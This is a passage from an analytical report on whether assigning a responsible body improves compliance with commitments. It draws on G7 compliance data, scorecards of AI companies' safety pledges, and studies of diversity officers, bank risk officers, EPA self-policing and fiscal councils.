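The two researchers also describe a 1999 study in which the political scientist Ella Kokotsis followed 83 promises by the United States and Canada. She found better compliance where the multilateral organisation, the ministerial institution within the G7 and the national government's coordinating centre were strong. Her study is better evidence for responsible bodies than any of the catalyst results, because she looked at the strength of actual institutions. But it covers only two countries and four subjects, from 1988 to 1995.

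### Creating a body

In *AI for Global Governance*, Rapson and Kirton used 5,994 assessments of G7 members to model whether a government fully met a commitment. Their chart shows an effect of +22 per cent when the G7 had formed a body of officials on the same subject, which is the strongest figure in favour of a responsible body.

The chart's percentages almost certainly refer to changes in the odds of meeting a commitment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which this type of model normally produces. The chart's heading calls them effects on probability, which cannot be literally right. The same chart gives +105 per cent for commitments that mention democracy or human rights. Members fully met 62 per cent of G7 commitments, and more than doubling that would give a probability above 100 per cent.

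At 62 per cent, the odds are 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63. Raising them by 22 per cent gives 1.99, a probability of about 67 per cent. Forming a body is therefore associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance that a typical promise is kept. The 22 per cent increase in odds is slightly larger than the increase for hosting the summit (19 per cent) and smaller than the increase for holding a ministerial meeting beforehand (30 per cent).

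Rapson and Kirton's model explains little of the variation in G7 compliance, even with all of its variables, which include economic conditions and the subject of the promise. Its McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much better the model fits the data than one with no variables, is 0.073. This measure tends to give lower values than the ordinary R², but 0.073 is still low. Rapson and Kirton conclude that much of compliance may depend on unknown factors or on chance.

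The study is also smaller than its 5,994 assessments make it look. Each promise is scored once for every member, and those scores tend to move together. Kirton and Cormier found that when Canada complied with a promise, each other member was about 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to comply too, depending on the version of the analysis. A body on a subject also exists either for all members or for none, so for testing the effect of such bodies, the sample size is closer to 700, the number of promises. Rapson and Kirton don't mention adjusting for this.

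They pick ministerial meetings on the same subject and strongly worded promises as the measures most likely to have a real effect, and leave out official bodies. In their earlier study of the G20, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson made the same choice, based on 5,407 assessments of 277 promises. Compliance in that study was 4.4 per cent higher when there was a ministerial meeting and 12.3 per cent higher when the promise was strongly worded. They warned readers not to assume that either one caused the higher compliance.

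### Which promises get a body?

The selection effect is the most likely way these correlations could mislead, and the G7's record on gender equality shows how it could work. Kulik (2026), in *G7 France*, found that compliance averaged 90 per cent for the best summits and 61 per cent for the worst. The best summits coincided with two ministerial meetings on gender equality and the creation of a new gender body, such as the Gender Equality Advisory Council, while the worst had only one such meeting.

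The large apparent benefit from institutions may instead reflect how much leaders cared about gender equality. Leaders who cared more may have written more about it, held more meetings, set up a council and kept their promises, even if the council itself contributed nothing. The leaders at the best summits also gave more of their communiqués to gender equality, 14 per cent on average against 12 per cent. That difference is small, but it suggests that the summits differed in other ways besides their institutions.

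When Kulik compares individual promises, the gap almost disappears. Promises with at least one catalyst averaged 76 per cent, and those with none averaged 73 per cent. References to a G7 body were among the catalysts that did best, although she gives no separate figure for them. Researchers have assessed only 53 gender promises, so a single score could account for the three-point difference. If about half of the promises had a catalyst, changing one promise's score from 100 to 20 per cent would move its group's average by three points.

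Selection could also hide a real benefit of these bodies, because leaders may create them for the promises they expect to be hardest to keep. None of these studies measures difficulty well. The Global Governance Program sorts promises by ambition, based mainly on whether the verb commits members to do more than before. Its manual reports 78 per cent compliance with the 2025 summit's ambitious promises and 35 per cent with the unambitious ones, and describes the better result for harder promises as a paradox. Most of that gap exists because the researchers halved the score for unambitious promises, from about 70 per cent, as a penalty for low ambition.

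Other results suggest that promises get lower compliance scores when outsiders can see exactly what is due. Kirton and Rapson found that compliance with G20 promises was 15 per cent lower when they contained a specific date. A date makes a promise harder to keep, and makes it harder to claim success with a few loosely related actions. If leaders tend to add a named body and a deadline to the same promises, the deadline could lower the scores enough to make a helpful body look useless. The effect of deadlines is unsettled, however, because the small health studies found that a one-year timetable helped.

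Researchers may have checked compliance least for the commitments whose wording comes closest to putting a specific body in charge. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) counts 85 commitments with an "internal mandate", which presumably means an instruction to one of the G20's own groups, but has a compliance score for only one of them. The highest average score in its table, +0.64, is for commitments with a mechanism for the G20 to hold itself accountable, but that average is based on only four commitments.

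### The record on AI

G7 members appear to have kept their AI promises unusually well. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92 per cent since 2018, compared with 78 per cent for all subjects since the summits began. He takes this as a sign that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The average comes from the first four assessments in the table. Researchers have assessed three other promises that mention AI, one from 2024 and two from 2025. The 2025 assessments are in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

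| Summit | What leaders promised | Body named | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | To promote retraining for new jobs | None | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and good practice | None | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | To try to rally partners around the G7's approach to AI | Global Partnership on AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | To set up the Hiroshima AI process, for discussions on generative AI | Ministers, a G7 working group and two international bodies | 100% |
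| Apulia, 2024 | To work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | None | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | To sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | None | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | To adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | None | 88% |

None of the seven commitments is to test a model, limit a dangerous ability or do anything else that would directly make AI safer. Two are meant to increase the use of AI. The Hiroshima commitment is the most closely related to safety, because the process it set up later produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. But the commitment was only to start discussions by the end of the year, so the 100 per cent figure measures only whether members did that.

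The two promises that name a body average 97 per cent, and the other five average 89 per cent. Leaving out the low score for retraining reduces the difference to less than 5 points. The Hiroshima promise also has the same problem as the 2026 Accord's promise to form internal teams, because the body was itself what was promised.

The high average may not have much to do with AI either, because scores for recent summits have been high on most subjects. According to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, all assessed promises averaged 96 per cent for 2023, 92 per cent for 2024 and 80 per cent for 2025, so the AI scores for those years are only 2 to 8 points higher. Scott finds in *G7 France* that compliance with digital promises more broadly averaged 74 per cent across 22 assessments, slightly below the G7's usual figure.

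The lowest score in 2025, 31 per cent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, the raw materials used in products such as batteries. That promise specified a document and its contents. Most of the AI promises ask governments to promote, explore or sustain something, and a government can nearly always point to a programme that fits.

Leaders have made AI promises much faster than researchers have checked them. By Scott's count, AI made up over 85 per cent of the 33 technology promises in 2024 and just over 67 per cent of the 70 in 2025. A few of the unchecked promises concern safety. In 2018 leaders promised to promote industry research on AI safety and to foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency, and Kirton's list shows no score for either. In 2024 they promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes and offices, to work towards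 a shared understanding of risk management. This promise concerned safety and named the bodies that would do the work, but it was not among the 20 researchers chose to assess that year.

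## Scorecards of AI companies' pledges

Researchers have not checked most of the G7's promises on AI safety, but they have scored AI companies' safety pledges several times. Some of these scorecards also record whether a company has an empowered safety team, works with a government institute or belongs to an industry forum. The scores can be used to compare companies with and without such bodies, but researchers did not design the scorecards to test whether the bodies help.

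### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough scorecard comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied their 30 yes-or-no criteria to all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. For each criterion, they looked for documents the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and technical reports. They went through the main documents by hand, then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

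Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole group settled their disagreements. The two initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6 per cent. Each item had only two possible scores, and companies ended up passing about 53 per cent of them, so two people handing out passes at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments and to companies documenting their work in different levels of detail.

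The average final score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had just five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

These scores are generous in places. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed all four watermarking items, which is largely why watermarking has the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92 per cent. The scorers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. For example, Meta passed the child-protection item because it works with two child-safety organisations, though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

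Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. The abstract gives the average score as 17 per cent, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three security measures in the detailed charts but is listed in the text among 11 companies with none. The lower figure is probably right, because the text says no company got full marks. Removing Palantir's three points would lower the overall average by only 0.6 points. The abstract of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives that overall average as 54 per cent rather than 53, but the results in both versions give 53.3.

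### Joining a body and doing the work

Five of the 30 items concern a responsible body or the exchange of information that such a body might organise.

| Item | Companies that passed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 | For some, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
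| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | A role in pre-launch reviews, or authority to block malicious users |

All 16 companies passed the first item by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed). Wang and colleagues did not give a second point for membership because they could not confirm that members shared information about risks there. A company could therefore keep the promise to join a forum without sharing any information about risks. Governments seem to have a similar imbalance. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, most are relatively strong on institutions and weaker on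 verification and accountability.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the item on sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models for testing. This is limited evidence that a responsible body helps, because the same institute was available to the other 14 companies, all members of its consortium, and none of them had such an agreement. Either they were less willing, or the institute preferred to start with the two developers whose models worried it most. The researchers also gave the point for having an agreement, regardless of how much information was shared under it.

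Google and Inflection, a small chatbot developer, were the only companies with an empowered trust and safety team. OpenAI failed this item despite its top overall score. Anthropic also failed it, although it describes safety as a central aim. Adobe had publicly described an AI ethics engineering team set up four years earlier, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power.

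The item-by-item scores allow a rough check of whether companies with an empowered team deliver more of their pledges. Leaving out the team item, Google and Inflection together passed 55 per cent of the remaining 29 items, though Google passed 76 per cent and Inflection 34 per cent. The other 14 companies also passed 55 per cent. This is the most direct comparison the scorecard offers, and it shows no difference, but it includes too few companies to settle much.

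Having a named team does not guarantee a high score. Inflection was in the first group of companies to sign the commitments and had a team with apparent authority, yet it scored 37 per cent overall, well below the average. The scorers found no satisfactory published evidence that it tested its models for dangerous behaviour or protected their weights. Because a trust and safety team deals with misuse, even a strong one may help with only one of the eight commitments and have no role in others, such as securing weights or reporting a model's limitations.

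### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest difference in the scorecard is between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for developers of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent.

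The Forum isn't formally in charge of any company's pledges, but it could plausibly have helped its members keep them. It publishes technical reports partly meant to make voluntary commitments easier to fulfil, and it gives its members a private place to exchange information about risks.

Some of the gap is circular, because Wang and colleagues gave Amazon and Anthropic two points simply for belonging to the Forum, and all six members earned both points. Leaving out these two items reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 30. The generous rule on watermarking narrowed the gap, because it gave nearly every company the same four points. Without both sets of items, members average 68 per cent and non-members 35 per cent, a gap of about 33 points, so these scoring quirks don't explain the difference.

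Differences between the companies are a better explanation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, with many staff to write policies and publish reports. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, because Apple and Nvidia are just as large and scored 13 and 50 per cent, while Anthropic is far smaller and scored 80. The members all develop their own advanced general-purpose models, and many of the commitments concern that work. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments make little sense for other signatories. For example, companies that mostly don't develop models promised to secure model weights.

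Early signing is also hard to separate from membership.

| | Forum members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 74% (six companies) | 37% (Inflection) |
| Signed later | No companies | 41% (nine companies) |

All six Forum members signed in July 2023, and Inflection was the only non-member that did. Inflection scored slightly below the average of the later signatories, which suggests that Forum membership, or something else the members share, matters more than signing early. One company is weak evidence, though, and Inflection was unusual. Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so there may have been few people left to keep its promises or write about them.

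The selection effect is probably the most serious problem. The companies that founded the Forum did so in the same month as the first White House commitments, and they may already have been the most willing to test their models and talk about it.

Amazon and Meta could have provided a better test because they joined later. A researcher could have scored them in April 2024 and again in December, then compared any improvement with that of companies such as Nvidia and IBM over the same months. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. In their results, Amazon and Meta scored 67 per cent each, while the four founders averaged 78 per cent. This could mean that the benefits of membership take time, or that the keenest companies joined first.

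### Which companies published a safety framework?

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is easier to score because outsiders can see whether a document exists. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker of the 16 original signatories. By the tracker's count, six had fully met the Seoul commitments just after the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

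Four more companies have signed since the summit, making 20. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number for that December. So ten months after the original deadline, 60 per cent of the signatories had kept this promise, and apparently no company had been added to the list since March.

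METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had published a summary of how it already governs AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for managing severe risks. Counting both would raise the total to 14 of 20, or 70 per cent.

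Forum members did better here too. All six have published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI). If membership made no difference, all six members would be among the 12 publishers only about 2 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to be luck, but companies already inclined to publish may have been more likely to join the Forum. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so neither the promise made there nor anyone appointed to carry it out can have caused that policy.

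Google and Inflection, the two companies with an empowered team on Wang and colleagues' test, differ in this count too. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a framework, and Inflection doesn't.

None of the counts records who inside each company had the job of writing the framework. A study of responsible bodies would need that information, and it should be possible to collect. A researcher could ask all 20 signatories whether they named someone, when, and what other duties that person had. The eight that missed the deadline would be especially informative, since a few of them may have appointed someone and still published nothing.

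### Governance grades

Several organisations regularly grade AI companies, and some include governance as a category. The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, using a total of 37 indicators. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows four of the six areas and the record on Seoul frameworks from METR's lists.

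| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms | Seoul framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | B+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | B− | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | C− | Did not sign |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D− | D | C− | No |
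| xAI | F | D | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | D− | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F | No |

The governance grade has four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy for staff who report dangers is public, how good it is, and whether staff feel safe using it. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit in a way that someone could enforce. None directly measures whether the company has put somebody in charge of its commitments. The closest indicator, on whether a company has clear owners for its risks and independent oversight of them, is part of the safety frameworks grade, where the experts combined it with three others.

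A company's written policies can also be better than its practice. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality, but undermined by Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company. This is how decoupling would appear in a scorecard, and the experts could spot it only because the dispute had become public.

The experts' advice is more relevant to responsible bodies than their letter grades are, because the grades don't separately measure whether such a body can overrule management. The experts raised that concern about two of the three highest-ranked companies. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal team that reviews evidence about dangerous models. At Google DeepMind, they found it unclear which internal body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

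No index appears to test whether companies with better governance scores keep more of their promises. The Institute averages its six grades into an overall score, so governance counts as one part of good conduct, not as a possible cause of the rest. The published grades allow a crude test if they are converted to numbers on the Institute's own scale. Across the nine companies, the correlation between governance and safety framework grades is 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But governance correlates just as closely with information sharing, at 0.95, so the governance grade may largely reflect how much a company publishes.

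The current harms grade is a more independent comparison because it relies partly on tests that outsiders run on the companies' models. Its correlation with governance is lower, at 0.77. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had worse governance grades than Meta but better current harms grades. With only nine companies, the difference between 0.77 and 0.95 could easily be chance, though we would expect a lower correlation here if openness explained part of the connection between governance and the other grades.

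xAI's record shows how little a published framework can mean. The company has kept the Seoul promise to publish one, yet the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure linking the limits in its framework to decisions about releasing a model. A scorecard that counted documents would put xAI level with Anthropic. The Institute's grades put it near the bottom, because its experts also considered what the document commits the company to do.

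Promises to pause development are harder to keep than promises to publish, because a company that pauses could lose its position in the market. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes its headline from the Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. These four companies also have the best governance grades.

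A company with a good governance grade may still drop a promise that becomes hard to keep. Zhang and colleagues describe how Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. The company's reason was a collective action problem, in which one developer achieves little by stopping if its rivals continue. The experts graded Anthropic after this change, and it still received the highest governance grade of the nine companies, since none of the four governance indicators measures whether a company has kept its pledges. This doesn't show that good governance makes companies break promises, because companies with little governance had mostly made no detailed pledge to pause that they could break.

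### Silence and failure look the same

These scorecards all depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents showed too little and when they found no documents. But only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, committed companies to publishing anything. A company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence of it and score close to zero on them.

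DeepSeek may be a real example. Zhang and colleagues note that the company has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave it an F for risk assessment. They may well be right that the tests were inadequate, but outsiders cannot check.

The Institute tries to fill such gaps with a survey of 35 questions, but this creates another bias. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, which accounts for most of the governance grade, so companies that answered could supply evidence that the others didn't. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators under information sharing. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent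 no answers, and not answering could explain part of that fall.

In 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories about their progress for *MIT Technology Review*. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking, and less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues regard her findings as broadly in line with their own. That agreement is reassuring, but both she and they relied on what companies disclosed and could not inspect what happened inside them.

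For a study of responsible bodies, the trouble is the same as with the G7 scores: a body could raise a score just by publishing more. If the scorers never give credit by mistake, then roughly

score = k × d

where k is the share of promises that the company keeps and d is the share of those for which it publishes convincing evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies with and without a safety team both keep 60 per cent of their promises. Those with a team document 80 per cent of what they do, because the team writes reports, and those without document 50 per cent. The first group would score 48 per cent and the second 30 per cent. An 18-point advantage would appear although the teams had not caused a single extra promise to be kept.

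This bias is likely, because a team in charge of commitments will often also write about them. Anthropic, for instance, has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments next to the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend the practice to other companies, but stress that the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met their standard. The page does make the company's record easier to find and score.

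Security work could produce the opposite bias. A competent security team might advise its company not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the description could help a thief. Suppose such a team raises the share of security promises kept from 60 to 70 per cent, but the company now publicly documents only 40 per cent of that work instead of 50. Its score falls from 30 to 28 per cent even though it has become safer. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest scores of the eight, and some companies that scored zero on it may be doing the work without disclosing it.

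## Comparative studies of responsible bodies outside AI

The scorecards of AI companies mostly assess each company at a single point in time, so they can't show whether a company improved after creating a safety team. Researchers in other fields have followed workplaces, banks and factories for years, and have often been able to compare each one before and after it put somebody in charge of a goal. In banking, they could also study what happened when a law required banks to make the appointment.

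### Diversity officers and committees

The most favourable evidence for responsible bodies comes from efforts to diversify management in US companies. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied whether seven corporate programmes increase the share of managers who are women or black. Three of them put somebody in charge: full-time diversity staff, a committee drawn from several departments, and an affirmative action plan, which normally came with an officer who set annual goals and tracked progress. Of the other four, training and performance evaluations were meant to make managers less biased, and networking and mentoring were meant to give women and minorities better contacts.

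Larger US employers must report to a federal agency each year how many people of each sex and race they employ in each type of job. The three sociologists took these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and asked personnel managers when each workplace had started and stopped each programme. They compared each workplace with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between keen and reluctant employers.

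The table shows how a manager's odds of belonging to each group changed once a programme was in place. "Unclear" means the change was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | Unclear | +4% |
| Mentoring | Unclear | +24% | Unclear |
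| Networking | +8% | Unclear | −9% |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | Unclear | −8% |
| Diversity training | Unclear | −7% | Unclear |

Only the three programmes that put somebody in charge were followed by gains for at least two groups and losses for none. Some of the gains were small in absolute terms because so few managers had been black. In the average workplace that created a committee, black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of managers, and white women from 23 to 26 per cent. The data put nearly all managers in one category, so the gains may have been mostly in junior posts.

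Committees did at least as well as full-time staff, and for black women they did better by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. This counts against Thompson's view that adding a duty to people's existing jobs is not enough, since committee members had other work to do. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may succeed by getting people from different departments to take responsibility for the goal. If so, a committee that includes the engineers who train an AI company's models might work better than a separate safety office.

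Some of the other programmes also had better results where there was a responsible body. Mentoring was associated with a rise of about 35 per cent in black women's odds where there was a responsible body, but made no clear difference to them where there was none. Networking was followed by a fall of about 16 per cent in black men's odds without a responsible body, but only about 5 per cent with one. Of the 12 combinations of programme and disadvantaged group, four had significantly better results with a responsible body and none had significantly worse. A responsible body may therefore be most useful for making sure that colleagues carry out other programmes properly.

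Comparing each workplace only with itself is important here. Kalev and colleagues cite a 1991 study of 89 California state agencies, in which those with affirmative action programmes desegregated their jobs more slowly than the rest. But the agencies with programmes had been more integrated at the start, so they may have had less desegregation left to do.

The method doesn't account for changes in willingness over time. If a new chief executive set up a committee and promoted more women in the same year, the committee might wrongly get credit for the promotions. Kalev and colleagues looked at the two or three years before each programme began, in case an earlier event, such as a looming lawsuit, had caused both the programme and the hiring. Adding these years barely changed their results. They also found that programmes worked no better for the employers that adopted them first, who were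 presumably the most committed. These checks are reassuring, but they would miss an employer that became more committed just before it set up a committee.

The data have other weaknesses. Personnel managers recalled when programmes had started, sometimes decades earlier, though the results were similar when the researchers used only the years from 1990. Responsible bodies were also rare. The estimates for full-time diversity staff depend on the roughly 730 of 16,265 yearly records (about 4.5 per cent) in which such staff were present.

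The general lesson that goals do better when someone is responsible for them probably applies to AI safety, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. A diversity officer could track the company's progress with an annual count, which also went to a federal agency, but a safety officer has no comparable number. The closest equivalents, such as the share of models tested before release, measure how much work was done rather than how much danger it prevented.

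### Risk officers in banks

Banks are in some ways closer to AI companies, because their responsible bodies exist to prevent rare disasters and have to restrain colleagues who make money by taking risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether US banking groups with strong risk departments were safer. They scored each group every year on an index of six measures, including the experience of the directors who oversee risk, how often those directors meet, and how the chief risk officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. They used relative pay as a proxy for the risk officer's authority, which outsiders can't observe directly.

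Groups that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk is the danger of very large losses, which the researchers measured by a group's average share-price return on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in the year. Higher scores also went with lower tail risk from 1995 to 2010. In an earlier version of the paper, which used the 74 largest listed groups, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found the same relationship when they compared each group with itself over time.

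Cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by using changes in their index of risk-management strength at similar banks to predict changes at each bank, assuming that a bank partly copies its peers for reasons unrelated to its own risks. The approach is only partly convincing, because an industry-wide scare could lead every bank to promote its risk officer and cut its lending at the same time.

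A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), better separated the effect of risk oversight from banks' choice to adopt it. It used the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. The study covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and focused on those that had no such body when the law passed and so had to create one.

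The economists first compared these banks with others that were subject to the law but already had the required body. If the bodies reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had just created one. They then compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it, which should be similar except that the law applied only to the larger ones.

Neither comparison showed that risk committees or chief risk officers made banks safer, and the first produced weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased risk. Risk did fall after the law passed, so someone who looked only at banks with new risk officers would have seen them become safer and might have credited the officers.

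Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk departments had less risk, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that creating a risk committee or officer had no effect. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined the posts so broadly that every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. Their index therefore compares strong risk departments with weak ones and can't show the effect of having one at all. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested that effect, but they counted any executive with "risk" in their title and couldn't judge from company documents whether that person knew the job.

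Other research that Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise fits this explanation. One group of researchers found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board, but that a risk committee made no difference. Another study concluded that the risk committees that financial companies formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to use more derivatives, contracts that can multiply losses. They explain this by moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

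What the body does may matter more than whether it exists. *Risk governance*, another study of US banks, examined boards that adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk their bank should accept. The banks' financial performance improved significantly, and the practices were strongly associated with tail risk. Safety frameworks are similar in that AI companies use them to set limits in advance. But well-run banks may have been more likely to adopt the practices, so this study is weaker evidence than the one on the Dodd-Frank Act.

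That study could also have missed a modest benefit, because few banks are close to either threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act introduced stress tests and trading restrictions too, which may have hidden the effect of one new officer. Even so, the study is the most useful warning here for the 2026 Accord, whose signatories have promised to create teams and board committees by a deadline, much as the law required of banks. Outsiders will easily confirm that these exist but will struggle to find out whether they have any power.

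The bank studies measure risk through share prices, which AI researchers can't do. A bank's shareholders lose money when its bets go wrong, so they have reason to watch for danger. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a programme in which companies inspect their own factories and report any violations, usually in return for lower penalties. This resembles a voluntary AI safety pledge. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an early study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short of whether factories that joined the programme became cleaner. On average they did, with fewer accidents that released toxic pollution. But the researchers found strong evidence of improvement only at factories that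 already had a clean record, and none at those with a history of violations.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines why some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves and others don't, using data on US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. The paper concludes that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

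Competitors matter for AI because a company that spends money on safety falls behind if its rivals escape scrutiny. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Inspections that cover every company reduce this disadvantage by imposing similar costs on all of them.

The first study found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of factories that had promised to police themselves, and the second found that companies keep such promises more often under heavy scrutiny. A regulator that rewards a promise with fewer inspections may therefore remove one of the reasons to keep it. That might be harmless for a factory with a long clean record, but AI companies have been making safety pledges only since 2023, so regulators have little history for judging which companies to trust.

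Kalev and colleagues found a similar pattern among employers. Government contractors in those years had to follow affirmative action rules, but winning a contract did not by itself increase the share of women or black people in management. At contractors whose compliance federal officials had reviewed, the odds of being in management rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and black men. Diversity training was also associated with gains for those two groups at contractors, but with losses for white and black women at other companies.

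Outside pressure doesn't strengthen every internal body. Having full-time diversity staff was associated with a rise of about 23 per cent in black women's odds at companies without government contracts, but only 8 per cent at companies with them. Contractors typically already had somebody responsible for compliance, so diversity staff may have had less to add.

Short and Toffel's two studies are evidence about the conditions under which companies keep their promises, and they support the hypothesis that a responsible body needs somebody outside to report to. Neither study compares factories that had a compliance officer with those that didn't. Both also depend on failures being visible. The EPA can detect a toxic leak and trace it to a factory, but a company that skips half of its safety tests on an AI model may never have an accident.

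### Fiscal councils and budget rules

Governments also make promises about their own conduct, and budget rules are among the easiest to check. Members of the European Union, for example, have promised to keep their annual deficits to 3 per cent of national income. Many countries have a fiscal council, a small public body independent of the finance ministry, which assesses the government's forecasts and reports publicly on whether its plans comply with such rules. It usually has no authority to block a budget.

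Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, used an International Monetary Fund database of fiscal councils and found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied more with their budget rules. They call the evidence tentative because many councils were new and differed widely in what they did.

A government can use an optimistic forecast to hide that it is breaking a borrowing rule. Suppose its budget forecasts a deficit of 2.8 per cent of national income by assuming unusually strong growth. The government appears to comply when it passes the budget, and by the time the deficit turns out to be 3.6 per cent, it has already spent the money. If a council publishes a forecast of 3.5 per cent beforehand, the government can't use the excuse that nobody could have known.

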